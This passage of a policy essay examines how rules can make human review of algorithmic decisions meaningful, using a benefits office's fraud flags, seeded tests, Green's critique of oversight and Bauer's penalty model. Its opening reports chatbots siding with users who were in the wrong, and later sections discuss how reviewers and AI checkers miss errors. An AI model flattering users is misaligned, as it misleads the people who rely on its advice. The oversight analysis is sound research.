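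Of these instruments, the ban has the strongest penalties but covers the fewest conversations. The developers' own rules cover nearly all conversations, but nobody outside the company can enforce them. A regulator could partly address this by requiring companies to publish the results of standard tests, such as how often a chatbot sides with users who most people think are in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues ran a test like this on 11 models, using 2,000 posts from an online forum where members had judged the writer of each post to be at fault. On average, the models told the writer they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

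### What public education can do

The AI Act's literacy duty concerns staff, so the general public depends on schools, universities and public campaigns. Lund and Teel (2026), in *AI Literacy*, examined four literacy frameworks, from the US Department of Labor, Penn State University, UNESCO, and the European Commission with the OECD. They argue that all four train people to be careful consumers who check outputs and use AI responsibly, but don't prepare them to question who builds these systems or to take part in governing them. They attribute this to the interests of the institutions that write the curricula, which they say are typically the ones that create AI systems. That explanation doesn't fit their own examples very well, since none of the four frameworks comes from a chatbot company.

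A related criticism is that literacy programmes shift responsibility from companies to users. Lund and Teel don't make this criticism, but their description of the careful consumer helps explain it. If a literate user is someone who checks what a chatbot says, then the man's quarrel with his brother looks like his own failure, and the company that trained the chatbot on users' approval no longer seems responsible.

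The criticism is particularly strong for personal advice, because the man can't check what the chatbot says about his brother's motives the way he could look up a legal citation. Knowing more about AI may not protect him. Cheng and colleagues found that the effect of sycophancy hardly changed when they accounted for people's attitudes to AI, personality and demographics, though they didn't test whether training helps.

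Education could still teach a few useful habits. Lund and Teel recommend "counter-prompting", or asking a chatbot for opposing views and for what its answer leaves out. The man could ask it to tell the story as his brother would. This takes seconds, but he would do it only if he doubted his own version, and the chatbot's agreement makes him less likely to doubt it.

### When the outside reading is better

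People often consult a chatbot because they don't trust their own reading of a situation, and they may be right not to. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts ranked advice from language models above the most popular advice on Reddit, including for effectiveness and warmth. The experts judged only the text, not the results of following it. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports an experiment with 3,793 adults on four common biases, including the tendency to stick with a bad plan because of money already spent. It found that AI can make decisions less biased, but that the effect depends on the bias and the AI's design.

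A rule that made chatbots defer to users would sometimes leave a dangerous mistake uncorrected. A man with chest pain knows better than any chatbot that it hurts, but not what is causing it. If he says "it's only stress" and the chatbot accepts this out of respect for his interpretation, he could die.

Feelings are harder, because people can be wrong about those too. The man might insist that he isn't angry in a plainly furious message, and a good friend would point out his anger. Under the Interpretive Override Score, the same remark from a chatbot would count as a fault, however accurate and kind. Kim grants that people's reports of their own feelings are fallible, and says that AI should be "counsel, never judge". But a measure that penalises every contradiction also discourages counsel. A better measure would penalise a chatbot for repeating an interpretation after the user has considered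 and rejected it, except in emergencies such as a threat of suicide.

That would leave the man free to reject an outside interpretation but would not keep him from hearing one. It would not help his brother, whose motives neither the man nor the chatbot could know. It would have been more useful that night for the chatbot to ask whether his brother had said why it had to be Friday.

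## Whether a rule can require meaningful interpretation

Legislators can do little about how a man interprets a private matter, such as a quarrel with his brother. They can more easily regulate the benefits office, because it has staff, budgets and records. A rule could require a caseworker to be present, to have the conditions she needs to read a file properly, to record her reasons, or to catch the software's mistakes. Each of these requirements is closer to the rule's purpose than the one before it, but harder to check.

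### Presence, conditions, reasons and results

To check that a person was present, an inspector needs only a name and a time beside each suspension, and the office can supply both by paying someone to click. A rule requiring presence still has some use, because a complete absence of people is easy to prove, and the Dutch fine on Uber rested on such an absence. But regulators no longer treat presence as enough. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reports that under the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI, putting a person between the system and the decision doesn't take the system out of the AI Act's high-risk class if that person can't in fact overturn its output.

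Article 14 of the AI Act mostly sets conditions, which take longer to inspect. The inspector could compare caseloads with working hours, open a file on the caseworker's screen to see whether the court letter is there, and follow a few overrides to see whether a supervisor reversed them. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) gives examples of possible checklist items, such as whether someone has made the overseer aware of her tendency to trust AI too much, and whether there is a stop button. The office could meet both by showing her a single slide about that tendency and installing a button.

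A longer checklist wouldn't solve this, because, as Langer and colleagues point out, the details it could include are endless. Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for an effective overseer. A rule can give overseers power and knowledge and help limit exhaustion, but it can't give them fitting intentions. For example, a caseworker who is given fifteen minutes for each file can still spend twelve of them on her phone. The ICO's *adm impact assessment* (2026) also mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently, as one would expect while each decides for itself what conditions are sufficient.

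A rule requiring reviewers to write down their reasons would give the inspector something to read. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends asking reviewers for a reason when they agree with the system as well as when they disagree, and auditing a sample of the agreements for rubber-stamping. A reviewer could easily comply without thinking by using a stock phrase, such as "File reviewed, concerns remain". An inspector could detect this by taking ten reasons, removing the names and asking an outsider to match them to the ten files. Someone who guesses will get one right on average, so a score of one or two suggests that the reasons would fit any claimant.

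A language model can write a reason that fits the file, and the caseworker can paste it in unread. Auditing a sample of cases where the caseworker agreed with the AI has a similar weakness. If one approval in ten was careless, an auditor who rereads 29 approvals has about a 95% chance of including at least one careless one. But if the AI's flag was right, she will find a correct decision with a plausible note and no sign that the caseworker approved it without thinking.

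A rule could instead cover results, requiring the office to show that its reviewers catch errors. An inspector could check this by planting errors for them to find. In *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, the British regulator (the ICO) expects organisations to test their review process, for instance on a sample of decisions. It also lists, but only as an option, "mystery shopping", in which the organisation supplies deliberately misleading information to see whether the reviewer disagrees.

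### What a seeded test can show

A seeded test hides cases with known answers among a reviewer's ordinary work. Suppose an inspector gives each of two caseworkers 100 invented claims that the software has flagged. In 50, the flag is wrong and a document in the file explains why. In the other 50, the claimant is cheating.

| | Caseworker A | Caseworker B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags overturned, of 50 | 5 | 10 |
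| Right flags overturned, of 50 | 5 | 0 |
| Share of all flags overturned | 10% | 10% |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 50 | 60 |

An office that monitored only override rates would see no difference between A and B. But A overturned right and wrong flags equally often, so her overrides give no evidence that she can tell right flags from wrong ones. She made as many correct decisions as someone who approved everything. B's overrides were all correct. If she had picked ten flags at random, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about 1 in 1,700, so she was almost certainly responding to something in the files.

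The test has to include correct flags as well as wrong ones. If the inspector planted only wrong flags, a caseworker who paid every claim without opening it would get full marks. Adding up the harm each caseworker prevented wouldn't show whether they had read the files either. If cutting off an honest household is worse than paying a fraudulent claim, even A's random overrides do some good, and in this test she would do more good by paying everyone, which may be a reason to do so.

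B still missed 40 of the 50 wrong flags, and the test doesn't measure her catch rate very precisely. For a share $\hat p$ observed in $n$ cases, a common formula for the 95% interval, the Wilson interval, is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

Reviewer B caught 10 of 50 wrong flags, so the 95% confidence interval for her catch rate runs from about 11% to 33%. She would clearly fail if the law required reviewers to catch half of all wrong flags, but 50 flags are too few to tell whether she would meet a requirement of a quarter.

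Four times as many cases would roughly halve the uncertainty. With 40 caught out of 200, the interval is about 15% to 26%. But B would have to review 400 invented files, which would take a full working week at six minutes each. Testing four caseworkers on 100 files each would give about the same precision for the team as a whole. Seeded tests are therefore much better for judging an office than for judging one employee, and they suit agreements with staff that let managers see only office-wide error rates.

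Cost is one reason Langer and colleagues don't recommend testing everyone. Designing tests takes expertise, results from one workplace may not hold in another, and it is unclear how often to repeat the tests after the software or staff change. They suggest combining the approaches, for example by starting with a checklist and testing only where its results are unclear. But they warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, particularly if auditors accept justifications an organisation thought of afterwards.

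An office that wrote its own test could even pass a results rule without much thought. It might plant claims with birth dates in the future, which anyone would catch. The inspector should therefore choose the cases, perhaps by adapting old suspensions that claimants overturned on appeal. Those are mistakes caseworkers actually made, though they leave out the ones nobody appealed.

The office might also have a second AI system check the flags and tell the caseworker which to overturn. This could be a sensible use of software, but the two systems may make the same mistakes. Bauer cites an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which, on one leaderboard task, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

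A low score also doesn't show what went wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people oversaw AI agents' work in which researchers had planted defects. One defect left refunds out of a balance instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge together with an equal refund would expose it, because the balance should be zero. In 35 instances, participants produced evidence that could have revealed the planted defect, and in five they investigated plausible but unrelated risks. Producing evidence that could reveal the defect didn't guarantee that they caught it. Likewise, a caseworker may never open the court letter, or may open it and not see why it matters, and an office would need a different remedy for each problem.

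### Reviewers who know they are being tested

Airport screeners know that fictional weapons will appear on their screens, but not when. Caseworkers could likewise be told that test claims will be mixed in with their real files, but not when. Direct evidence on how this knowledge changes a reviewer's behaviour is hard to find, though it probably makes her more careful. That is a benefit if the test claims arrive all year round, since she can catch them only by reading every file as though it might be a test. If the inspector announces the week of the test in advance, the office will learn only how well its staff read files that week.

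When half the planted flags are wrong, caseworkers soon learn to expect mistakes and probably find more of them as a result. The test may therefore greatly overstate the catch rate in an office whose software is nearly always right. The inspector could plant wrong flags in, say, one of every 50 files, but a caseworker who reviews 68 files a day would then need about 37 working days to see 50 wrong flags.

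Reviewers' performance can also change between tests. Oversight in *Looks Fine to Me* improved from the first round to the second, while the American radiologists who worked with a blood-clot tool rejected far fewer of its flags by the second year. A single test is therefore weak grounds for certifying a reviewer permanently or dismissing her.

### Questions with no correct answer

Seeded tests need cases with a known answer. Testers can invent a file in which they know whether the claimant is cheating, but they can't know whether a 27% chance of fraud is enough to stop a family's rent money. That depends on how the harm of wrongly stopping the money compares with the harm of paying a fraudulent claim. Langer and colleagues give fairness as another example, since it has several definitions that a system can't satisfy all at once.

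An inspector can still test whether caseworkers respond to the right things. She could prepare 40 claims in two versions, with and without a document like the court letter, and give each caseworker a random mix. If they stop payments equally often in both versions, the letter isn't affecting their decisions. She doesn't need to know which claims they should have paid, as long as everyone agrees that the letter should matter. She could also change only the claimant's name, to test whether caseworkers respond to something that shouldn't matter.

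This test is close to an experimental version of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's idea of tracking. It detects caseworkers who ignore relevant facts or respond to irrelevant ones, but not an office whose staff consistently give the rent money too little weight. Somebody other than the inspector has to decide how much weight the rent money should get.

### Green's case against oversight policies

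The results so far assume that reviewers could pass a reasonable test if the office gave them a fair chance. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's school of public policy, doubts that they could. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies and argued that people can't reliably do what the policies require and that the policies make bad systems look acceptable. An agency can answer any complaint about its software by saying that a human makes the final decision, and the agency and the vendor can then both avoid responsibility for any harm the software causes.

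Green's argument is mainly about the decision to adopt the software at all. Legislators might refuse to buy it if they believed that nobody would catch its mistakes. This differs from the worry about the moral crumple zone, in which the person nearest the system takes the blame.

Overrides can't make up for a poor tool, as the invented figures show. Of the 670 flags in the benefits office, 490 are on honest households. Suppose the office stops every flagged payment unless a caseworker overturns the flag, and real mistakes are as easy to spot as the planted ones. If every caseworker were as good as B, 98 of those households would keep their payments and 392 would lose them. Caseworkers would have to catch 90% of the wrong flags to bring that number below 50. It would be much easier for the office to stop using flags to suspend payments.

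Green was still making the practical point when he told the Financial Times that human overseers have tight schedules and many cases to review, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

### Humanwashing

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) gives Green's second complaint its name. The term, modelled on "greenwashing", means using language about humans to put an AI system in the best possible light without disclosing its drawbacks. The paper's main example is the phrase "human in the loop".

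They trace the phrase "in the loop" to remote-controlled machines, where there was an actual loop. Sensors sent information to an operator, and her instructions went back to the machine. A decision system usually has no such return path. When the caseworker stops a payment, nothing goes back to the tenancy register or the bank that supplied the data. The phrase is also ambiguous, because being "in the loop" can mean controlling a process or only being kept informed about it.

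Laws can encourage companies to be vague about the human's role. Wilson and colleagues say the AI Liability Directive, an EU proposal that the Commission has since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role. Companies therefore had a reason to mention a human without specifying what that person did.

The paper suggests asking anyone who claims to have a human in the loop whether that person takes part in training the system or in its decisions, what effect the person is supposed to have, and what evidence there is of that effect. If the person has no evident effect on decisions, the claim is probably humanwashing, according to the paper. These are good questions for a journalist or a purchasing department, but the conclusion is a little hasty. An office may simply never have measured its caseworkers' effect, which is a different fault from their having none. The paper argues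 a position and offers no new data, but the research it proposes, which includes surveying reviewers and observing them at work, would help distinguish these cases.

### Who has to prove that oversight works

Green wants to replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm in a decision, an agency would have to justify using one at all and have evidence that its proposed human oversight will work. The public would then be able to examine the justification through a democratic process that could approve or reject it.

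In the benefits office, the director would have to run something like the seeded test before buying the software. If caseworkers caught 20% of wrong flags, she would have to publish that figure and couldn't just write "a caseworker reviews every flag" in her proposal. An elected council might still approve the software, since few voters claim benefits and many dislike fraud, so majority approval gives an unpopular group little protection. But the council would at least know how few wrong flags caseworkers catch.

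One reply from defenders of human review is that people sometimes catch errors, as the child welfare workers in Allegheny County did. This is evidence against the claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but it doesn't show that they usually can, and those workers had information the tool lacked.

Another reply is that testing in advance will always miss something. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list every possible action and failure of a general-purpose AI agent, and that testing long sequences of actions is too expensive for most organisations. Someone therefore has to supervise the agent while it runs. This argument is persuasive for agents but less so for fraud scores, because a tool that does one thing thousands of times is among the easiest kinds of software to test. The same paper also says that reviewing outputs alone doesn't reliably catch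 errors, which Green could cite in response.

A more constructive reply is that oversight often fails because it is badly designed. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), its effectiveness depends on whether errors are detectable, whether overseers can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. Suppose 80% of wrong flags can be detected from the file, caseworkers notice 60% of those, and the supervisor upholds half of their overrides. The office then corrects only 24% of its wrong flags. Better training could raise that to 40% at most, while stopping the supervisor from reversing sound overrides would raise it to 48% without any training. The paper also divides oversight among several people, such as an operator who monitors single outputs, an expert who reviews borderline cases, and developers who follow the system over time.

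Green could accept all of this and still ask to see the results. The two sides seem to agree that oversight can fail and that organisations should measure it. They disagree about what an office should do until there is evidence. Green would have it wait. His opponents can reply that waiting also harms people, because the caseworkers who pick out suspicious claims without software make mistakes too, and nobody has tested them either.

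The fairest version of Green's rule would therefore have the office compare the new arrangement with the present one on the same past files. If the software and its reviewers together cut off fewer honest households and miss no more fraud, the office has a case for using them. It should then repeat the comparison, because reviewers who are alert during a pilot may not be alert two years later.

### What a penalty can do

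Rules usually come with penalties, and a penalty works only if somebody can prove the offence. Suppose the office saves about 145 hours by giving 670 flags two minutes each instead of fifteen. At €40 an hour, that is €5,800. If there is a 2% chance that a regulator will discover and prove that the reviews were superficial, the fine has to exceed €290,000 to outweigh the saving. The regulator could raise the fine or improve its chances of proof, but a much larger fine without better proof may only encourage the office to write longer notes.

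Bauer looks at a different kind of penalty that businesses write into their contracts. Suppose a firm offers to assess the office's claims with AI and says a skilled person is ready to correct it. The office can't tell from the assessments whether that person is still skilled, especially when the AI is good and she rarely has to step in. The firm could make its claim believable by promising to pay if an assessment fails, since a firm with no real human backup couldn't afford to make that promise.

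Let $v$ be the value of the job and $\theta$ the chance that the client can prove a failure. The payment the firm promises for a proven failure fully covers the client on average only if it is at least $v/\theta$. The payment also can't exceed what the firm can pay or what a court will enforce. In Bauer's model, $\theta$ falls when the checker relies on the same underlying AI model as the system she is checking, because the two make the same mistakes. If clients could normally prove 85% of failures and shared mistakes reduce that share by 40%, $\theta$ is 0.51, and the firm has to promise at least 1.96 times the value of the job.

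Courts may refuse to enforce so much. Since a 2015 Supreme Court ruling, English law has allowed a contractual penalty unless it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the innocent party. Bauer assumes that a court would treat maintaining human capability as such an interest only if clauses of that kind could really distinguish firms that have it from firms that don't. Whether they could depends on how much businesses expect courts to enforce. Let $m$ be the multiple of the actual loss that businesses expect. The multiple then moves according to

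$$m_{\text{next}}=1+\lambda F(m)$$

where $F(m)$ is the share of cases in which a promise of $m$ times the loss would be enough, and $\lambda$ is how far above the loss a court will go when it recognises the interest. Bauer sets $\lambda$ at 3 for England. If businesses expect a multiple of 2, about 46% of cases qualify and the next expectation is 2.38, and so on up to 4. If they start at 1.5, only 1% qualify and the expectation falls to 1.03, then to 1. At 1, courts enforce only the actual loss, and no promise can prove that a firm has a capable reviewer. The tipping point is 1.77.

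In the model, a temporary shock can have permanent effects. If insurers stop covering AI work and firms can no longer pay more than 1.5 times the value of a job, the expected multiple falls below the tipping point within three periods and stays there even after the insurance returns. Bauer concludes that keeping modest cover during a crisis may be worth more than restoring generous cover later.

The model depends heavily on the assumption about courts. Bauer knows of no judgment that has recognised this interest, and says one ruling against it would refute the argument for that country. He calibrated the numbers from legal sources and his earlier work instead of estimating them from data, and the English figure comes from a single dispute over interest on a late payment. A computer has verified some of the proofs, which checks the logic but not the assumptions. Firms could also avoid the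 doctrine by wording the payment as a price adjustment, which would limit any harm from it to the cost of drafting. Bauer discloses that he runs a compliance firm.

The model also doesn't include a caseworker. In it, a firm either maintains a capable reviewer or doesn't, so the model can't show that a higher penalty makes anyone read a file more carefully. It doesn't cover regulators' fines, and the man whose payment the office stopped isn't a party to the contract.

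### Holding people to the same standard as software

If reviewers are part of the system, testing only the software seems odd. In *The ‘human exception’ in AI governance*, Hardoon (2026), a former chief data officer of Singapore's central bank, calls on organisations to judge every decision maker, human or machine, by the same measurable standards. He points out that call centres keep full transcripts of AI voice agents and monitor the agents for changes in behaviour, while supervisors use occasional samples to judge human operators who handle the same kinds of calls. He would audit people for bias, limit their authority and monitor them in real time for fatigue, as drowsiness alerts do in modern cars.

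He expects employees and unions to resist, executives to worry about morale, and regulators to be reluctant to reopen labour law. He treats these mainly as obstacles, but some are good objections. Unlike software, a caseworker has a private life and might become afraid to disagree with her manager if someone is recording how often she does so. The works-council rights that protect her from individual monitoring exist partly for that reason.

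Equal strictness would also require different tests for software and caseworkers. An office can run its software on 5,000 wrongly flagged claims overnight, which would measure a 20% catch rate to within about one percentage point. The same test would take a caseworker 500 hours and would change how she reviews claims. The part of Hardoon's demand worth keeping is a common measure. If the provider publishes how many honest claims the software flags, the office can publish how many of those flags its caseworkers overturn, and how many correct flags they overturn by mistake. Claimants care about the combined result of software and review, and a strict limit on that result would let the office decide whether to improve the software, the review or both.

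### What to require, what to encourage and when to do without

The table sorts the parts of meaningful interpretation by how far a rule can reach them.

| Component | What a rule can do | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Power to change the result before it takes effect | Require it | Follow a sample of overrides to the payment |
| Enough time, the whole file and the local error rate of the flags | Require them | Compare caseloads with hours, and open files on the reviewer's screen |
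| A record of why she agreed or disagreed | Require the record, though not that it gives her real reason | Ask an outsider to match reasons to files |
| Ability to tell right flags from wrong ones | Require the office to test it, publish the result and meet a minimum as a team | Seeded tests with cases the inspector chose |
| Attention to this particular file | Make it likelier | Seeded cases all year round |
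| Openness to the claimant's explanation | Make it likelier | Paired files with and without the explanation |
| Good judgment where no answer is correct | Make it likelier, and let an accountable body weigh the harms | Compare how different reviewers decide the same file |

Requiring a component is worthwhile only if the office can provide it. Where it can't, a rule that demands better review will mostly just improve the paperwork. For example, the software may act before anyone can look. The facts that would expose a mistake may be known only to the claimant, with no time to ask him. The office may be unable to pay for more than 72 seconds a file. Or it may run a fair seeded test and find that its caseworkers, even with proper time and training, overturn right and wrong flags equally often. In any of these cases, if a wrong decision does serious harm, the better rule is not to let the output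 count towards that decision.

The office could still use the software. If it used flags only to decide which files to open first, a caseworker who misread one would inconvenience an honest household with a phone call, and the office would depend much less on her interpretation.
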